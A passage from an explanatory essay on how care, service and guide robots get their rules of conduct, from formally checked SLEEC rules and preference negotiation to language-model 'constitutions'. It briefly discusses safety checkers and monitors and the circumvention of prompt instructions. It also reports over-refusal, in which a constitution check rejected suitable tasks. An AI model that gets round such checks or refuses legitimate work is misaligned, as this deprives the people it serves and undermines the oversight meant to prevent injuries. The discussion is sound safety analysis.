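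A perfect score also does not show that the rules say what their authors meant. To deal with several exceptions, De Sanctis and colleagues use a translation into ordinary logic that they take from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023). For a condition *C*₀ with exceptions *C*₁ and *C*₂, and matching responses *O*₀, *O*₁ and *O*₂, the robot does

- *O*₀ if *C*₀ is true and *C*₁ is false,
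- *O*₁ if *C*₀ and *C*₁ are true and *C*₂ is false,
- *O*₂ if all three are true.

Each exception therefore counts only if the one before it is also true. This works for the curtains, where distress matters only if the user is undressed, but it has a worrying result for one mealtime rule. If a patient is not ready to eat, the robot reminds them, unless they are asleep, in which case it wakes them gently. If they are in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. Under the final exception, the robot alerts the nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, but this applies only if the patient is in REM sleep.

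In ordinary English, that last exception seems to protect every patient at risk, but under the formal reading it protects only those in REM sleep. If an at-risk patient is awake, the robot reminds them to eat. If they are in another stage of sleep, it wakes them gently and alerts the nurse only if this has not worked after five minutes. Other parts of the robot might still raise the alarm, since it receives glucose data from the patient's smartwatch. De Sanctis and colleagues say, about a similar rule on exercise, that severe physical problems should be handled in the robot's main program. But the tests could not reveal the mismatch, because the expected answers came from the same formal reading of "unless".

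### Who agreed to the rules

The software can't check whether a consistent set of rules is a good one. For example, a code with the single rule "never call emergency support" contains no contradiction. Whether ALMI's rules deserve trust depends partly on who had a say in them.

Townsend and colleagues want a wide group to take part, including users, carers, advocacy groups, community leaders and members of the public. The people at the Barcelona centre helped define what ALMI should do, a real contribution that patients in many robot projects don't get to make. But deciding whether a refusal should count for four minutes or one is a separate task. Calinescu and colleagues credit the rules to "stakeholders" without saying who they were. In the study by Kolyakov and colleagues, which also used ALMI, eight professionals wrote the rules: two engineers, a doctor, and one specialist each in ethics,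 law, philosophy, psychology and safety. None took part as a user or carer.

A narrower range of people contributed to the rules for the rehabilitation centre. De Sanctis and colleagues wrote the rules and then interviewed four academics, chosen because they were easy to reach and had published on SLEEC rules. All four worked in fields related to computer science, and the team interviewed no patients, nurses or dietitians. The experts did improve the rules. For instance, one proposed what the robot should do when a patient complains of being tired, and another refined the proposal.

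A patient might well have objected to the rules about food. If someone asks to eat outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they can't, unless their blood sugar is low. At mealtimes, if they want food that isn't in their diet plan, the robot lectures them and then gives them the planned meal. It offers a different approved dish only if the patient's exercise results allow it or the patient is particularly distressed. De Sanctis and colleagues record that these rules reduce the patient's autonomy and dignity. That record helps anyone reviewing the code, but it doesn't replace asking patients about the rules.

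The experts did not always agree. Two thought the rule against sharing a patient's data without consent protected autonomy, while a third saw it as a legal requirement. The researchers sided with the third expert. Their choice changed the rule's label but not the robot's behaviour. A disagreement about whether to call an ambulance would need a better procedure.

Townsend and colleagues do not expect discussion to settle everything, and think it may even reveal deeper disagreements. They suggest recording what people agree on, using it to define the remaining dispute, and adopting a policy for disputes that nobody can resolve. This demands more than the survey about Annie's medicine, which only counted votes, because people have to give reasons and respond to objections. But it leaves open who makes the final decision. For Calinescu and colleagues, unresolved disagreement can be a reason to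 cancel the robot, and they count that as a good outcome if the robot might otherwise violate norms. A company that has already spent millions may disagree. Cancelling the robot also hurts people who live alone and have nobody else to call for help on their behalf after a fall.

Many disputes about ALMI don't require everyone to agree. If two users differ on how long the robot should respect a refusal after a fall, each can choose a limit in advance, and the software can check that choice against the other rules before the robot accepts it. The smoke rule should stay the same for both, since neither can accept the risk of a fire on behalf of the family upstairs.

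## A shared service robot that weighs its users' preferences

ALMI looks after one person at home, so users who want different limits can each have the limits they want. A robot that guides visitors around a shopping mall can't always please everybody. If two people want it at once, one has to wait, and the robot needs a rule for choosing between them.

In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose using the users' own views about who should go first to settle such conflicts. In their example, a robot is guiding Alice to the bathroom. She is in a hurry and has a small child with her. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the robot to take him to the pharmacy.

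### Hard ethics and soft ethics

Reichert and colleagues, at the University of Bremen and the University of L'Aquila in Italy, base their proposal on a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In their version, *hard ethics* means laws and regulations, which the robot always obeys. *Soft ethics* means the users' ethical preferences, which each user may adjust and the robot follows within the law.

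Floridi himself (2018) draws the line differently in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*. He defines hard ethics as the moral reasoning that helps to make or change the law, and it can require people to break existing law. His example is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Soft ethics is about what people and organisations ought to do beyond complying with the law, and it also has to respect human rights.

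This difference matters for robots because a preference can be lawful but wrong. Somebody might want the robot to serve wheelchair users last, but that doesn't mean it should, even where no law forbids it. The L'Aquila version is simpler to program, but it needs a separate check on which preferences should count.

The argument for letting users adjust the robot is that designers can't know users' preferences in advance. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) point out that ethical preferences differ between people, change with circumstances and often conflict. They want designers to specify how a system acquires and updates preferences, but leave the preferences open until the system is in use.

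### From a questionnaire to a profile

An *ethical profile* is a stored ranking of what a user thinks should take priority in a given setting. Reichert and colleagues suggest that users could enter one when they register, adapt a default one, or let the robot learn it from their feedback.

Researchers at L'Aquila have worked on questionnaires for this purpose in a project called Exosoul, which aims to give people software that represents their moral preferences when they deal with automated systems. In the scheme described in *Exosoul* (Alfieri et al.), a user first gets a default profile based on a questionnaire, and the software then customises the profile. *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (Alfieri, Donati and colleagues) explains how the group built a survey of users' moral preferences.

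*On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces two of that survey's thirteen scenarios. In one, the ticket machine at a post office breaks down as you are leaving, and a clerk starts writing out numbers by hand. Do you stop and help? In the other, you find ripe fruit in a private park with an open gate and nobody around. Do you go in and steal some? People answer yes or no, then rate from 1 to 5 how much each of four things influenced their choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their personal experience, and respect for the law.

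Donati and colleagues treat the answers as evidence of *dispositions*, tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. Each scenario tests one or more of the four considerations. The post office scenario tests concern for others, and the fruit scenario tests respect for the law. Donati and colleagues then apply a tendency found in one scenario to every scenario that tests the same considerations.

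This is a large inference, because someone who would help a clerk with a queue might not give up a robot to a stranger, even though both situations test concern for others.

The method also needs a way to discard answers that don't fit the reasons given for them. Donati and colleagues consider a person inconsistent if they help the clerk but rate the consequences for others at 1. They have only begun to specify this check, and as described it seems too strict. A former post-office worker might help mainly because of personal experience, which is one of the reasons the questionnaire offers.

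Other researchers collect more information or avoid questionnaires. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) uses a 78-item questionnaire on personality, empathy, trust in robots and basic facts about the user. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), people play a role-playing game, and a language model infers their moral outlook from it. The researchers then compared the model's predictions with players' answers to ten yes/no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café to get a discount. Such methods may suit a robot that stays in someone's home for years, but few people would answer 78 questions for help with a brief task, such as finding a bathroom.

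The Exosoul questionnaire also has no question about who should go first when two people want the same robot. For a mall robot, it would be simpler to ask users that question directly.

### Alice, Bob and one robot

Reichert and colleagues give Alice and Bob these profiles, in which 5 is the highest priority and 1 the lowest. The last column shows whose situation each entry describes.

| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank | Applies to |
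|---|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 | Alice |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 | Bob |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 | Neither |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 | Alice |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 | Neither |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 | Neither |

To judge a request from one user's point of view, the robot adds up the ranks that this user gives to the conditions of the person asking. Reichert and colleagues call the total the *ethical impact* of the request. If *r*(*d*) is the rank for condition *d*, then

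*I* = Σ *r*(*d*),

where the sum covers every condition that applies to the person asking.

Alice's request scores higher than Bob's under both profiles. By Bob's ranks, her request scores 5 + 3 = 8 and his scores 4. By Alice's ranks, her request scores 4 + 3 = 7 and his scores 2.

The robot does not compare these totals directly. It negotiates with itself, taking each user's side in turn, and neither Alice nor Bob hears any of it. An offer consists of a user's goal and some of their conditions, with one more condition in each new offer. The robot scores the offer by the other user's ranks and subtracts the score of that user's own complete request:

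*U* = *I*(offer) − *I*(receiver's complete request).

Let *i* be the number of conditions in the offer and *n* the number of offers the receiver can make, which is one for each of their conditions. The rule is then:

- If *U* > 0, the receiver accepts, and the person who made the offer gets the robot.
- If *U* ≤ 0 and *i* < *n*, the receiver rejects the offer and makes a counter-offer.
- Otherwise the receiver quits, and the robot falls back on a default such as first come, first served.

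The person who interrupts makes the first offer. Bob's offer mentions that he is elderly, which gives *U* = 2 − 7 = −5 by Alice's ranks. She has two conditions, so the robot rejects the offer and makes a counteroffer for her. If the counteroffer mentions the child, *U* = 5 − 4 = 1 by Bob's ranks, and the robot accepts on his behalf and continues to the bathroom with Alice.

### When the order of the conditions matters

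Reichert and colleagues do not specify which condition an offer should mention first. If Alice's first offer mentions her hurry instead of the child, *U* becomes 3 − 4 = −1 by Bob's ranks. Bob has only one condition, so he quits and the default applies. Alice still keeps the robot because she was there first.

The order becomes important if the robot is serving Bob and Alice interrupts:

| | Child mentioned first | Hurry mentioned first |
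|---|---|---|
| Bob interrupts Alice | Agreement, Alice keeps the robot | No agreement, Alice keeps the robot |
| Alice interrupts Bob | Agreement, Alice gets the robot | No agreement, Bob keeps the robot |

In the bottom right case, Alice loses because the negotiation ends before the robot mentions the child, even though her complete request scores 8 under Bob's own profile and his scores 4.

This follows from the formula, but Reichert and colleagues also give a slightly different explanation in words, in which users quit only when they have no more conditions to reveal. On that reading, Bob would make a counter-offer first, and Alice would then get the robot with both conditions. But the same fault occurs if Alice also has crowd anxiety, which Bob ranks at 1. If she mentions the anxiety and then the hurry, her score reaches only 4, which is a tie. Bob has nothing left to reveal, and he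 keeps the robot.

A single robot could avoid all this by comparing the complete requests at once. Reichert and colleagues prefer the gradual method because it limits what each offer reveals and makes the decision easier to explain. Those are good reasons when two separate robots negotiate, but a shared robot already has both people's data, so revealing the conditions one by one hides nothing from it. It can still give a short explanation after comparing the complete requests.

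Comparing complete requests would not help when each person would give way to the other. Suppose Carol also has a small child, but ranks elderly people at 5 and people with children at 4. If Bob interrupts her, she gives way to him by 5 to 4, and if she interrupts him, he gives way to her by the same scores. The robot goes to whoever interrupts, which favors the less patient person.

### Two robots that negotiate for their users

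The mall system adapts an earlier one from *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025), in which two robots negotiate with each other. In the paper's main example, two robots are taking passengers to their airport gates in wheelchairs when they reach a lift with room for only one robot. This time Alice is an athlete with an injured leg, and Bob is an elderly traveller whose flight is about to board.

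Alice ranks injured people at 3, elderly people at 2 and people in an emergency at 5. Bob's robot first mentions his age, and Alice's robot refuses because 2 is less than 3. Bob's robot then adds that he is about to miss his flight, which counts as an emergency and raises his score to 7, so Alice's robot lets him go first.

Each robot reveals its highest-ranked condition first. When it has no more conditions to reveal, it sends an empty offer and keeps listening until the other robot has finished too. In the mall, this would ensure that Alice's child gets mentioned whatever the order. Reichert and colleagues' rule leaves out the empty offers, and it would be better to put them back.

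RobEthiChor also lets a user have a different profile in each setting. Bob might put his flight first at an airport but give way to an injured person in a hospital. Memon and colleagues invented ten users and tested all 45 pairs in both settings on two real TurtleBot 4 robots. The robots reached an agreement for 35 pairs at the airport (77.8%) and 33 in the hospital (73.3%), in 0.67 seconds on average. For 16 pairs, the result differed between the two settings.

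One system can therefore vary a robot's conduct with both the setting and the user. But the researchers wrote the profiles themselves, so we can't tell from the 16 pairs how often real people's priorities would change between an airport and a hospital.

Reichert and colleagues tested their system only in simulation, with a virtual version of TIAGo, the robot that ALMI uses. They invented ten users and ran each pair twice, so that each user interrupted the other once. All 90 results matched the answers they had worked out by hand. The robot usually decided within about 1.5 seconds, taking about 1 second in the smallest cases and 1.4 to 1.6 seconds in the largest, which had 100 conditions for each user. Loading the second user's data took about a second of this, so the negotiation itself is fast enough for a conversation.

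These are good tests of the software, but they are not evidence that the decisions are fair, because the expected answers came from the same invented profiles. Neither team has tried its system with real users' profiles, although both say user studies should come next.

### Misstated needs and selfish rankings

Bob could get ahead by lying. If he falsely told the app that he had a health condition and crowd anxiety, his request would score 10 instead of 2 by Alice's ranks, while her own would score 7.

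Reichert and colleagues reply that the robot uses fixed categories of emergency and checks some of them. It can scan a boarding pass to confirm that somebody is late for a flight, and it infers other conditions with its sensors. Otherwise, they assume that users cooperate, and they leave determined cheats to future work. This seems acceptable for a mall, where a lie makes somebody else wait a few more minutes. No document proves that somebody needs the bathroom, and asking people to prove a medical condition to a guide robot would be worse than putting up with some lies.

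A user can also gain an advantage without saying anything false. The robot uses Alice's ranks only to decide whether she should give way, so ranking other people generously can't help her get the robot and may make her lose it. A parent who ranks people with small children at 5 and everybody else at 1 would rarely have to give way to anyone without small children.

Reichert and colleagues argue that the profiles do not favour their owners, because the robot applies Alice's ranks to everyone equally. If she ranks parents highly, other parents benefit too. That is true, but she still gains from ranking her own situation highly, and she knows what her situation is when she fills in the profile. If many users noticed this, the robot would seldom find an agreement, and the default would decide most conflicts. (Cars whose owners choose an ethics setting create a similar temptation.)

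### People without a profile

The mall robot serves registered customers, who supply their profiles through an app. This leaves out a visitor without a smartphone. Reichert and colleagues mention default profiles that adapt over time, and a default could supply the missing ranks. But the robot would also need a record of the visitor's conditions. Without one, the visitor's request scores 0, and anyone with a single condition can interrupt and take the robot away.

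The same thing happens to registered customers who want privacy. Reichert and colleagues allow users to withhold their conditions, and warn that this may affect the service they get. Under the published rule, a user who withholds everything would lose the robot to any interrupter who reveals one condition. Losing the robot is too severe a consequence for not telling a shopping mall about one's health. As a minimum rule, the robot should finish guiding such a person unless there is an emergency.

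The robot could ask unregistered visitors whether their request is urgent. This would be better than guessing from their appearance, a practice Fiedler criticised in robots that adapt to each passer-by.

Privacy is also a concern for the people who take part. Reichert and colleagues respond that the robot keeps the two users' data separate, doesn't reveal either person's conditions to the other, and deletes the data when it no longer needs them. In RobEthiChor, each user's robot does send the conditions to the other robot, which deletes them after the negotiation, but the user's profile never leaves their own robot.

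### Age, health and discrimination

A robot that uses age or health to decide whom to serve may discriminate unlawfully, depending on the country and the reason for treating people differently. Letting disabled people go first is often lawful, and many public places do it, but giving somebody worse service because of their age or a disability is much harder to defend. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on both grounds, and Floridi treats the Charter as part of the minimum that any ethical approach in the EU must accept.

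Reichert and colleagues do not discuss discrimination law directly. They say in general terms that the robot always complies with the law and applies each user's ranks to everybody. But the mall would still need to know which priorities are lawful, and a rule that applies to everyone can still put one group at a disadvantage. Alice ranks disabled people at 2. If a disabled person with no other listed condition interrupted her, that person's request would score 2 against her 7 and lose. It would still lose if the mall made her rank disabled people at 5.

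Adding ranks together causes part of this problem. Under Alice's profile, someone who is in a hurry and nervous in crowds scores 6, while someone with a health condition scores 5. The system also records each condition only as true or false, so a mild illness counts as much as a severe one. Reichert and colleagues let emergencies override the negotiation, which covers the worst cases but not someone who is in pain and can't stand for long.

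The mall should have a lawyer review the list of priorities before using such a system. It should not let customers decide how much another person's disability counts, just as a human receptionist wouldn't ask Alice about that.

### Who chooses the options and the default

Users can rank only the options that the designers put on the list. The mall's list has six entries, and none covers people who have waited a long time or have nearly reached their destination. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that designers may build in their own beliefs when they choose these options, and they recommend involving ethicists or groups of users. They also suggest that a later version could consider how much of its current task the robot has completed. This seems essential, since leaving Alice ten metres from the bathroom would do little good.

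Someone also has to choose a default for when there is no agreement. In the RobEthiChor tests, 10 of the 45 pairs at the airport and 12 in the hospital reached no agreement, so the default would have decided roughly a quarter of the conflicts. Both teams describe first come, first served as a rule informed by hard ethics, but it is usually just a custom, and a hospital might reasonably prefer to go by medical need.

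Personal profiles suit choices that affect only the user, such as the robot's language or walking speed. They are much less suitable for deciding who goes first, because one customer's opinions then affect how the robot treats another. The mall should set the order of priority with the people who use the building and post it where they can read it.

Alice should still be able to let Bob go first. Memon and colleagues considered letting users settle the matter between themselves, but objected that people may not share a language, may be shy or may be unable to talk to each other. A robot can avoid most of these problems by asking Alice, in her own language, whether she is willing to wait while it helps somebody else. Reichert and colleagues cite studies in which people accepted an interruption more readily when they learned it would benefit another user. If Alice refuses or doesn't answer,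 the robot can take her to the bathroom and then come back for Bob.

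## Robots instructed in plain language by makers, owners and users

If a language model controls the mall's robot, the manager could also decide who goes first by typing "Finish taking one visitor to their destination before you help the next, except in an emergency", without programming any ranks or formulas. The robot's code of conduct can then be an ordinary document, and the owner can change how the robot behaves by editing it.

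A *language model* is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to respond to text with text. Many models now also accept pictures, sound and video. A model's *prompt* is the set of written instructions it receives before it starts work. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a robot model that Google released in July 2026. Developers prompt the model and list the robot's controls, such as its navigation system, as tools. The model receives video and spoken or written requests, chooses the next step and calls a tool to carry it out. A second model can turn that step into movements of the robot's body.

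Rules of conduct go into the prompt, next to the description of the job, so they are much easier to change than ALMI's rules. But software can't prove that a page of ordinary English is free of contradictions, the way it can with formally checked rules.

### Robot constitutions at Google DeepMind

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind calls such a text a *robot constitution*. Its researchers wrote an early one by hand for AutoRT, a system that sent robots around office buildings to collect training data. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 53 robots attempted tasks 77,000 times in four buildings over seven months. A robot's camera recorded what was in front of it, and a language model proposed tasks involving the objects there.

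The constitution had rules adapted from Asimov's laws, safety rules that kept the robots away from people, animals and sharp objects, and rules about the robots' physical limits, such as having only one arm. A person could also add their own command to it, such as to look for gardening tasks.

Ahn and colleagues tested the constitution in five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. Without the constitution, 9 of the 50 tasks the model proposed were safe and feasible, compared with 35 of 50 with it. A second check, also using the constitution, then cut this last set to 30 tasks, of which 25 were acceptable.

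The written rules made a large difference, but five unsuitable tasks still passed, and the second check seems to have rejected ten suitable ones. Such rejections matter little when a robot is only collecting data, but a hospital robot that refused more than a quarter of its legitimate deliveries would soon go unused. Ahn and colleagues warn that a model may not follow its prompt, and they kept human supervisors and conventional safety controls.

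People who write rules by hand also miss situations that they have never thought of. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, therefore had models write the rules:

1. Take a photograph of an ordinary home or office, from a camera on a robot or a person.
2. Have a model suggest a dangerous change, such as a small child next to the robot, and have an image generator add it.
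3. Have the model invent several situations that fit the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. Go through the rules and add each one to the constitution only if it is new and does not conflict with the others.
5. Have a model think of a case where a rule would go wrong, amend the rule, and repeat.

One picture from the second step shows a chainsaw on a table. Using the chainsaw to cut off a table leg is fine for a robot that demolishes wooden structures but terrible for a robot butler clearing the dinner plates. The fifth step amended Asimov's first law, which would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amended law allows the robot to minimise harm instead.

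Sermanet and colleagues do not want one constitution for all robots. A factory might require its robots to freeze whenever people are around, whereas a hospital needs robots that can work near them. One generated rule prohibited robots from touching door handles without adult supervision. This would severely limit most robots, but they think a healthcare provider might want a similar rule. They expect each organisation to edit its own constitution and let the people affected vote on the rules. Rules that nearly everybody accepts would form a shared core. This arrangement is close to the division between minimum and adjustable rules, though a vote has the same limits here as it had for Annie's medicine.

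### What a constitution adds

To compare constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of test questions. Its evaluation set has 2,273 instructions. Some go with pictures, some come from American hospital records of injuries, and others pose dilemmas, including some from science fiction. A model's *alignment rate* is the share of its answers that match people's judgements about whether an instruction is undesirable, and guessing gets about 50%.

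They ran the test in two ways. In the normal version, the model simply answered. In the reversed version, they told it to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution, which shows how much guidance the text itself provides. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
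| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The main result is the 84.3% in the last row, against 58.6% without a constitution. Most of that gain comes from the reversed test, where a model without a constitution has nothing to guide its answers. In the normal test the gain is only 4.1 percentage points, and even this may be an overestimate, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. A constitution that said only "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in the normal test, so the model's own common sense evidently accounts for most of the score there.

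Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) says that the robot model Google released in July 2026 is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer models probably need even less instruction to rule out dangerous actions such as waving a chainsaw about. But no model can infer that a particular ward wants silence after nine, or that its porters use the left-hand lift. An owner's text should be most useful for such local facts. ASIMOV can't test this, because it scores answers against the same human judgements whichever organisation the constitution is for.

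Length is a problem too. Ten rounds of amendments expanded the 128 rules from 12,520 characters to 297,982, or roughly 50,000 words. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before using it, but few ward managers would read one that long. It would also take up more than half of the text that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can handle at once, assuming about four characters per token (the unit in which models process text). A different set of 32 rules, amended twice, averaged 82.3% with only 12,545 characters, and nearly any owner would be better off with it.

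### Who may change what in an AI assistant

An owner who can edit every sentence of a robot's instructions can also delete the sentences that protect other people. Companies that make AI assistants have already faced this problem, because other businesses build products on the assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, have published rules about whose instructions take priority.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains some rules that only OpenAI can change and many defaults that users and developers (businesses and programmers who build on the model) can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example of each. A default discourages abusive language, but the assistant will usually make fun of a user who asks it to. It must refuse to help a user make a bomb, and no developer can change that. If two instructions conflict, the assistant follows the one with higher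 authority.

Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build products on its model Claude, and the users of those products. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets an operator give the assistant another name and personality, limit it to certain tasks, and widen or narrow what users may change. Users have less power, but they can ask for blunter feedback, for example.

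Operators may limit how much the assistant helps users, but they may not direct it to work against those users. Whatever the operator wants, the assistant should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services if a life is at risk. It should not trick them into believing they are talking to a human, or help anybody act illegally against them, for example by collecting their data without authorisation.

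Much of this would suit a care robot. A hospital could forbid the robot to fetch alcohol for Emma, as an operator can rule out a topic, but it couldn't have the robot pretend that the bottle was empty.

### Where the comparison with robots fails

The assistants' rules give bystanders no authority. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be considerate towards people other than operators and users, but to treat what those people say as information and not as orders. That is sensible for an assistant that reads somebody's email, since a stranger's message shouldn't be able to direct it. But under the same rule, a pedestrian who shouted "Stop!" would have no authority over a robot heading for her on the pavement. A robot needs a few commands that anyone can give, most obviously the command to stop.

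Users can stop using an assistant they dislike, or look elsewhere for help it won't give. Emma can't easily do either, so she also needs to be able to override refusals made for her own safety.

Refusing is also simpler in a conversation, because an assistant that declines to write something leaves the user roughly where they were before. A robot that declines to go on is still standing in the corridor, as the porters in the Danish hospital basement found, and one that is helping a patient out of a chair can't safely let go.

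A robot also has to work out who is talking. The software behind an assistant can label each typed message as coming from the operator or the user, but a robot hears voices in a room and can't easily tell a nurse from a visitor who claims to be one. Badges can identify staff on a hospital ward, but they don't solve the problem on the street.

More than one company may make a robot. Google supplies models for Apollo 2, a humanoid robot built by Apptronik, so each company could assume the other has written the minimum rules. The company that sells the complete robot seems the right one to be responsible for those rules, because it knows how heavy the robot is and how hard it can push.

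### One robot with a ward prompt and a street prompt

Suppose a city buys two identical wheeled robots, each with one arm. One works in the city's hospital and the other picks up litter. The maker has put the following text in both, and the city can't edit it. (All the prompts in this example are invented.)

> Stop when anybody tells you to or steps in front of you. Never push a person. If you are in somebody's way, back up to the nearest clear space. If anybody asks, tell them who owns you and how to reach a person. Call for help if somebody is hurt.

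The hospital adds:

> You carry medicines and linen on the oncology ward. When you arrive, show a blue light and send the nurse a message. Do not start conversations. Take new deliveries only from staff with a badge. Wait outside a patient's room until somebody invites you in.

The contractor that runs the litter robot for the city adds:

> You pick up litter around the market square from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If a passer-by tells you to go away, work somewhere else and come back later. Leave anything that might belong to somebody, such as a bag or a blanket. Don't keep pictures unless there has been damage or an injury.

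The robots now behave differently, although nobody has changed their program code. A visitor can stop the ward robot but can't give it a new delivery, while anyone on the square can send the litter robot to another corner.

Now the ward manager adds a sentence: "From 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., leave routine linen in the store room and don't message the nurses about it." The robot should accept this because the ward is entitled to decide when the robot interrupts people, and nobody loses any protection.

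The contractor, who is behind schedule, adds, "If somebody won't move, keep edging towards them until they do." The robot should refuse, because this contradicts the maker's first rule. The person in the way isn't a user, so a list of protections for users would not have helped, but the maker's text covers him because it uses the word "anybody".

The best time to reject an instruction that breaks a rule is when the contractor saves it. The maker's software could show which rule it breaks and keep the old prompt in force. If the robot detected the conflict only once it was on the square, it might hit a pedestrian first.

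A third sentence, "Keep to the schedule even when people are in the way," would be harder to classify. It might mean that the robot should skip a crowded corner or force its way through. The software should ask the contractor which they meant.

### Vague rules and conflicting instructions

Generated constitutions contain many sentences like that. One from Sermanet and colleagues tells the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions". That rule would be welcome at a patient's bedside, but it would stop a litter robot that took it literally from picking up cans. Another rule in the same constitution tells the robot to follow instructions carefully, without specifying whose.

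A model has to interpret such rules, and its interpretation can be odd. Sermanet and colleagues tested a "constitution officer", a model that monitored people over a video call and checked their instructions against a constitution. It correctly flagged using a knife on somebody's hand, but it also flagged cutting a banana because one rule protected fragile items. It flagged cutting an egg too, because it classed the egg as a living thing. The researchers did not count this as a clear mistake, since people disagree about eating animal products.

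An owner can fix the banana problem by adding one sentence, but every exception may cause trouble in other situations. In the ASIMOV results, ten rounds of amendments improved the 128 generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse. After editing a prompt, an owner should rerun a fixed set of test situations, including some unrelated to the edit.

When an owner's instructions conflict with a user's, it helps to tell the model whose come first. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), a paper on models that handle both text and images, includes a prompt that instructs the model to think through how the two sets of instructions relate and to prioritize the system prompt, which the deploying business usually writes. This doesn't resolve conflicts within the owner's own text. If a ward's prompt forbids the robot to disturb a nurse who is with a patient but also requires it to announce urgent drugs at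 once, both instructions have the same authority, and somebody on the ward has to choose between them.

People can also get around these written instructions, so a rule that prevents injuries should not depend on the prompt alone. Speed limits and emergency stops can work without the language model. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks each command against its own constitution before the robot's body carries it out. They have not built the whole system. In a small test with seven dangerous driving commands, the simplest version of the check caught five, and several better versions caught all seven. Such a checker would be a good place for minimum rules, because the owner could edit the main prompt without changing them. Sermanet and colleagues also suggest regularly comparing a robot's constitution with an official copy on a trusted server to reveal whether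 someone had altered it.

### Judging a scene and acting in it

Most ASIMOV questions describe the situation in writing, but a robot on a ward has to notice for itself that a child has walked up behind it, and respond in time. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, found that models tended to score lower on images, video and actions than on text. In one task, the model is told that each of its arms can carry 10 kilograms and has to point to the objects it may lift.

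*ARC* (2026), a paper on the governance of robots in use, points out two further weaknesses in those results. No model reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body, and small models that run on the robot itself scored lower than large ones that run in a data centre. A hospital robot that switches to its small model when the wireless connection fails might therefore follow the same code less well in a basement with poor signal than on the ward. The hospital should ask the maker about this before buying the robot.

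More recent benchmarks come closer to what a robot has to do. *GuardianBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise when the scene in front of them makes an ordinary instruction dangerous. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that a yes-or-no judgement isn't enough, and also tests whether a model identifies the risk and handles it. For example, a hospital ward robot that refuses to cross a wet floor should also tell someone about the puddle.

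Google introduced its own newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a robot can refuse tasks that break its operating limits, trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, hold off on tasks it probably can't do, and ask for human help when an instruction or a scene is unclear. An owner's prompt relies on these abilities. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the benchmark but gave no scores.

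Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a real humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume only when the area was clear. They also say that the model followed safety instructions and detected people better than its predecessor. It was less dependable at judging from video which fifth of a task was under way, and was right 57.4% of the time. That is well above the 20% expected from guessing, but a rule such as "wait until the nurse has finished changing the dressing" needs a similar skill and would often fail at that rate.

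*ARC* adds that a good result on ASIMOV-Agentic would not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The hospital has to decide that, then test whether the robot complies in the hospital's corridors. Before the robot carries any medicines, staff could step in front of it, call "stop" from behind it, give it an order while not wearing a badge, and leave a trolley across its path. They should repeat these tests after every change to the prompt or the model, because a new version of the model may interpret the same instructions differently.

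## Cars with an ethics setting chosen by the owner

In an unavoidable crash, a self-driving car could protect either the people inside it or the people outside. Lawyers, philosophers and psychologists have argued for over a decade about whether the owner should choose. Owners could be tempted to put their own interests ahead of strangers', like the contractor who told a litter robot to keep edging towards people to save time, but with lives at stake.

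### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagined a car control with three settings. On *altruistic*, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. On *impartial*, every life counts the same and the car takes the course that kills fewer people, with a default or a random choice if the numbers are equal. On *egoistic*, it always saves its passengers. The passenger, who in a private car is usually also the owner, sets the knob and can change it from trip to trip, for instance when a child is on board.

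In real crashes it is rarely certain who will die, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a sliding version. The passenger gives their own life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − *x* for the life of a person outside. Suppose that swerving would kill the passenger with probability *p*, and going straight would kill a pedestrian with probability *q*. The car swerves if

*x* · *p* < (1 − *x*) · *q*.

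Here are four of their examples:

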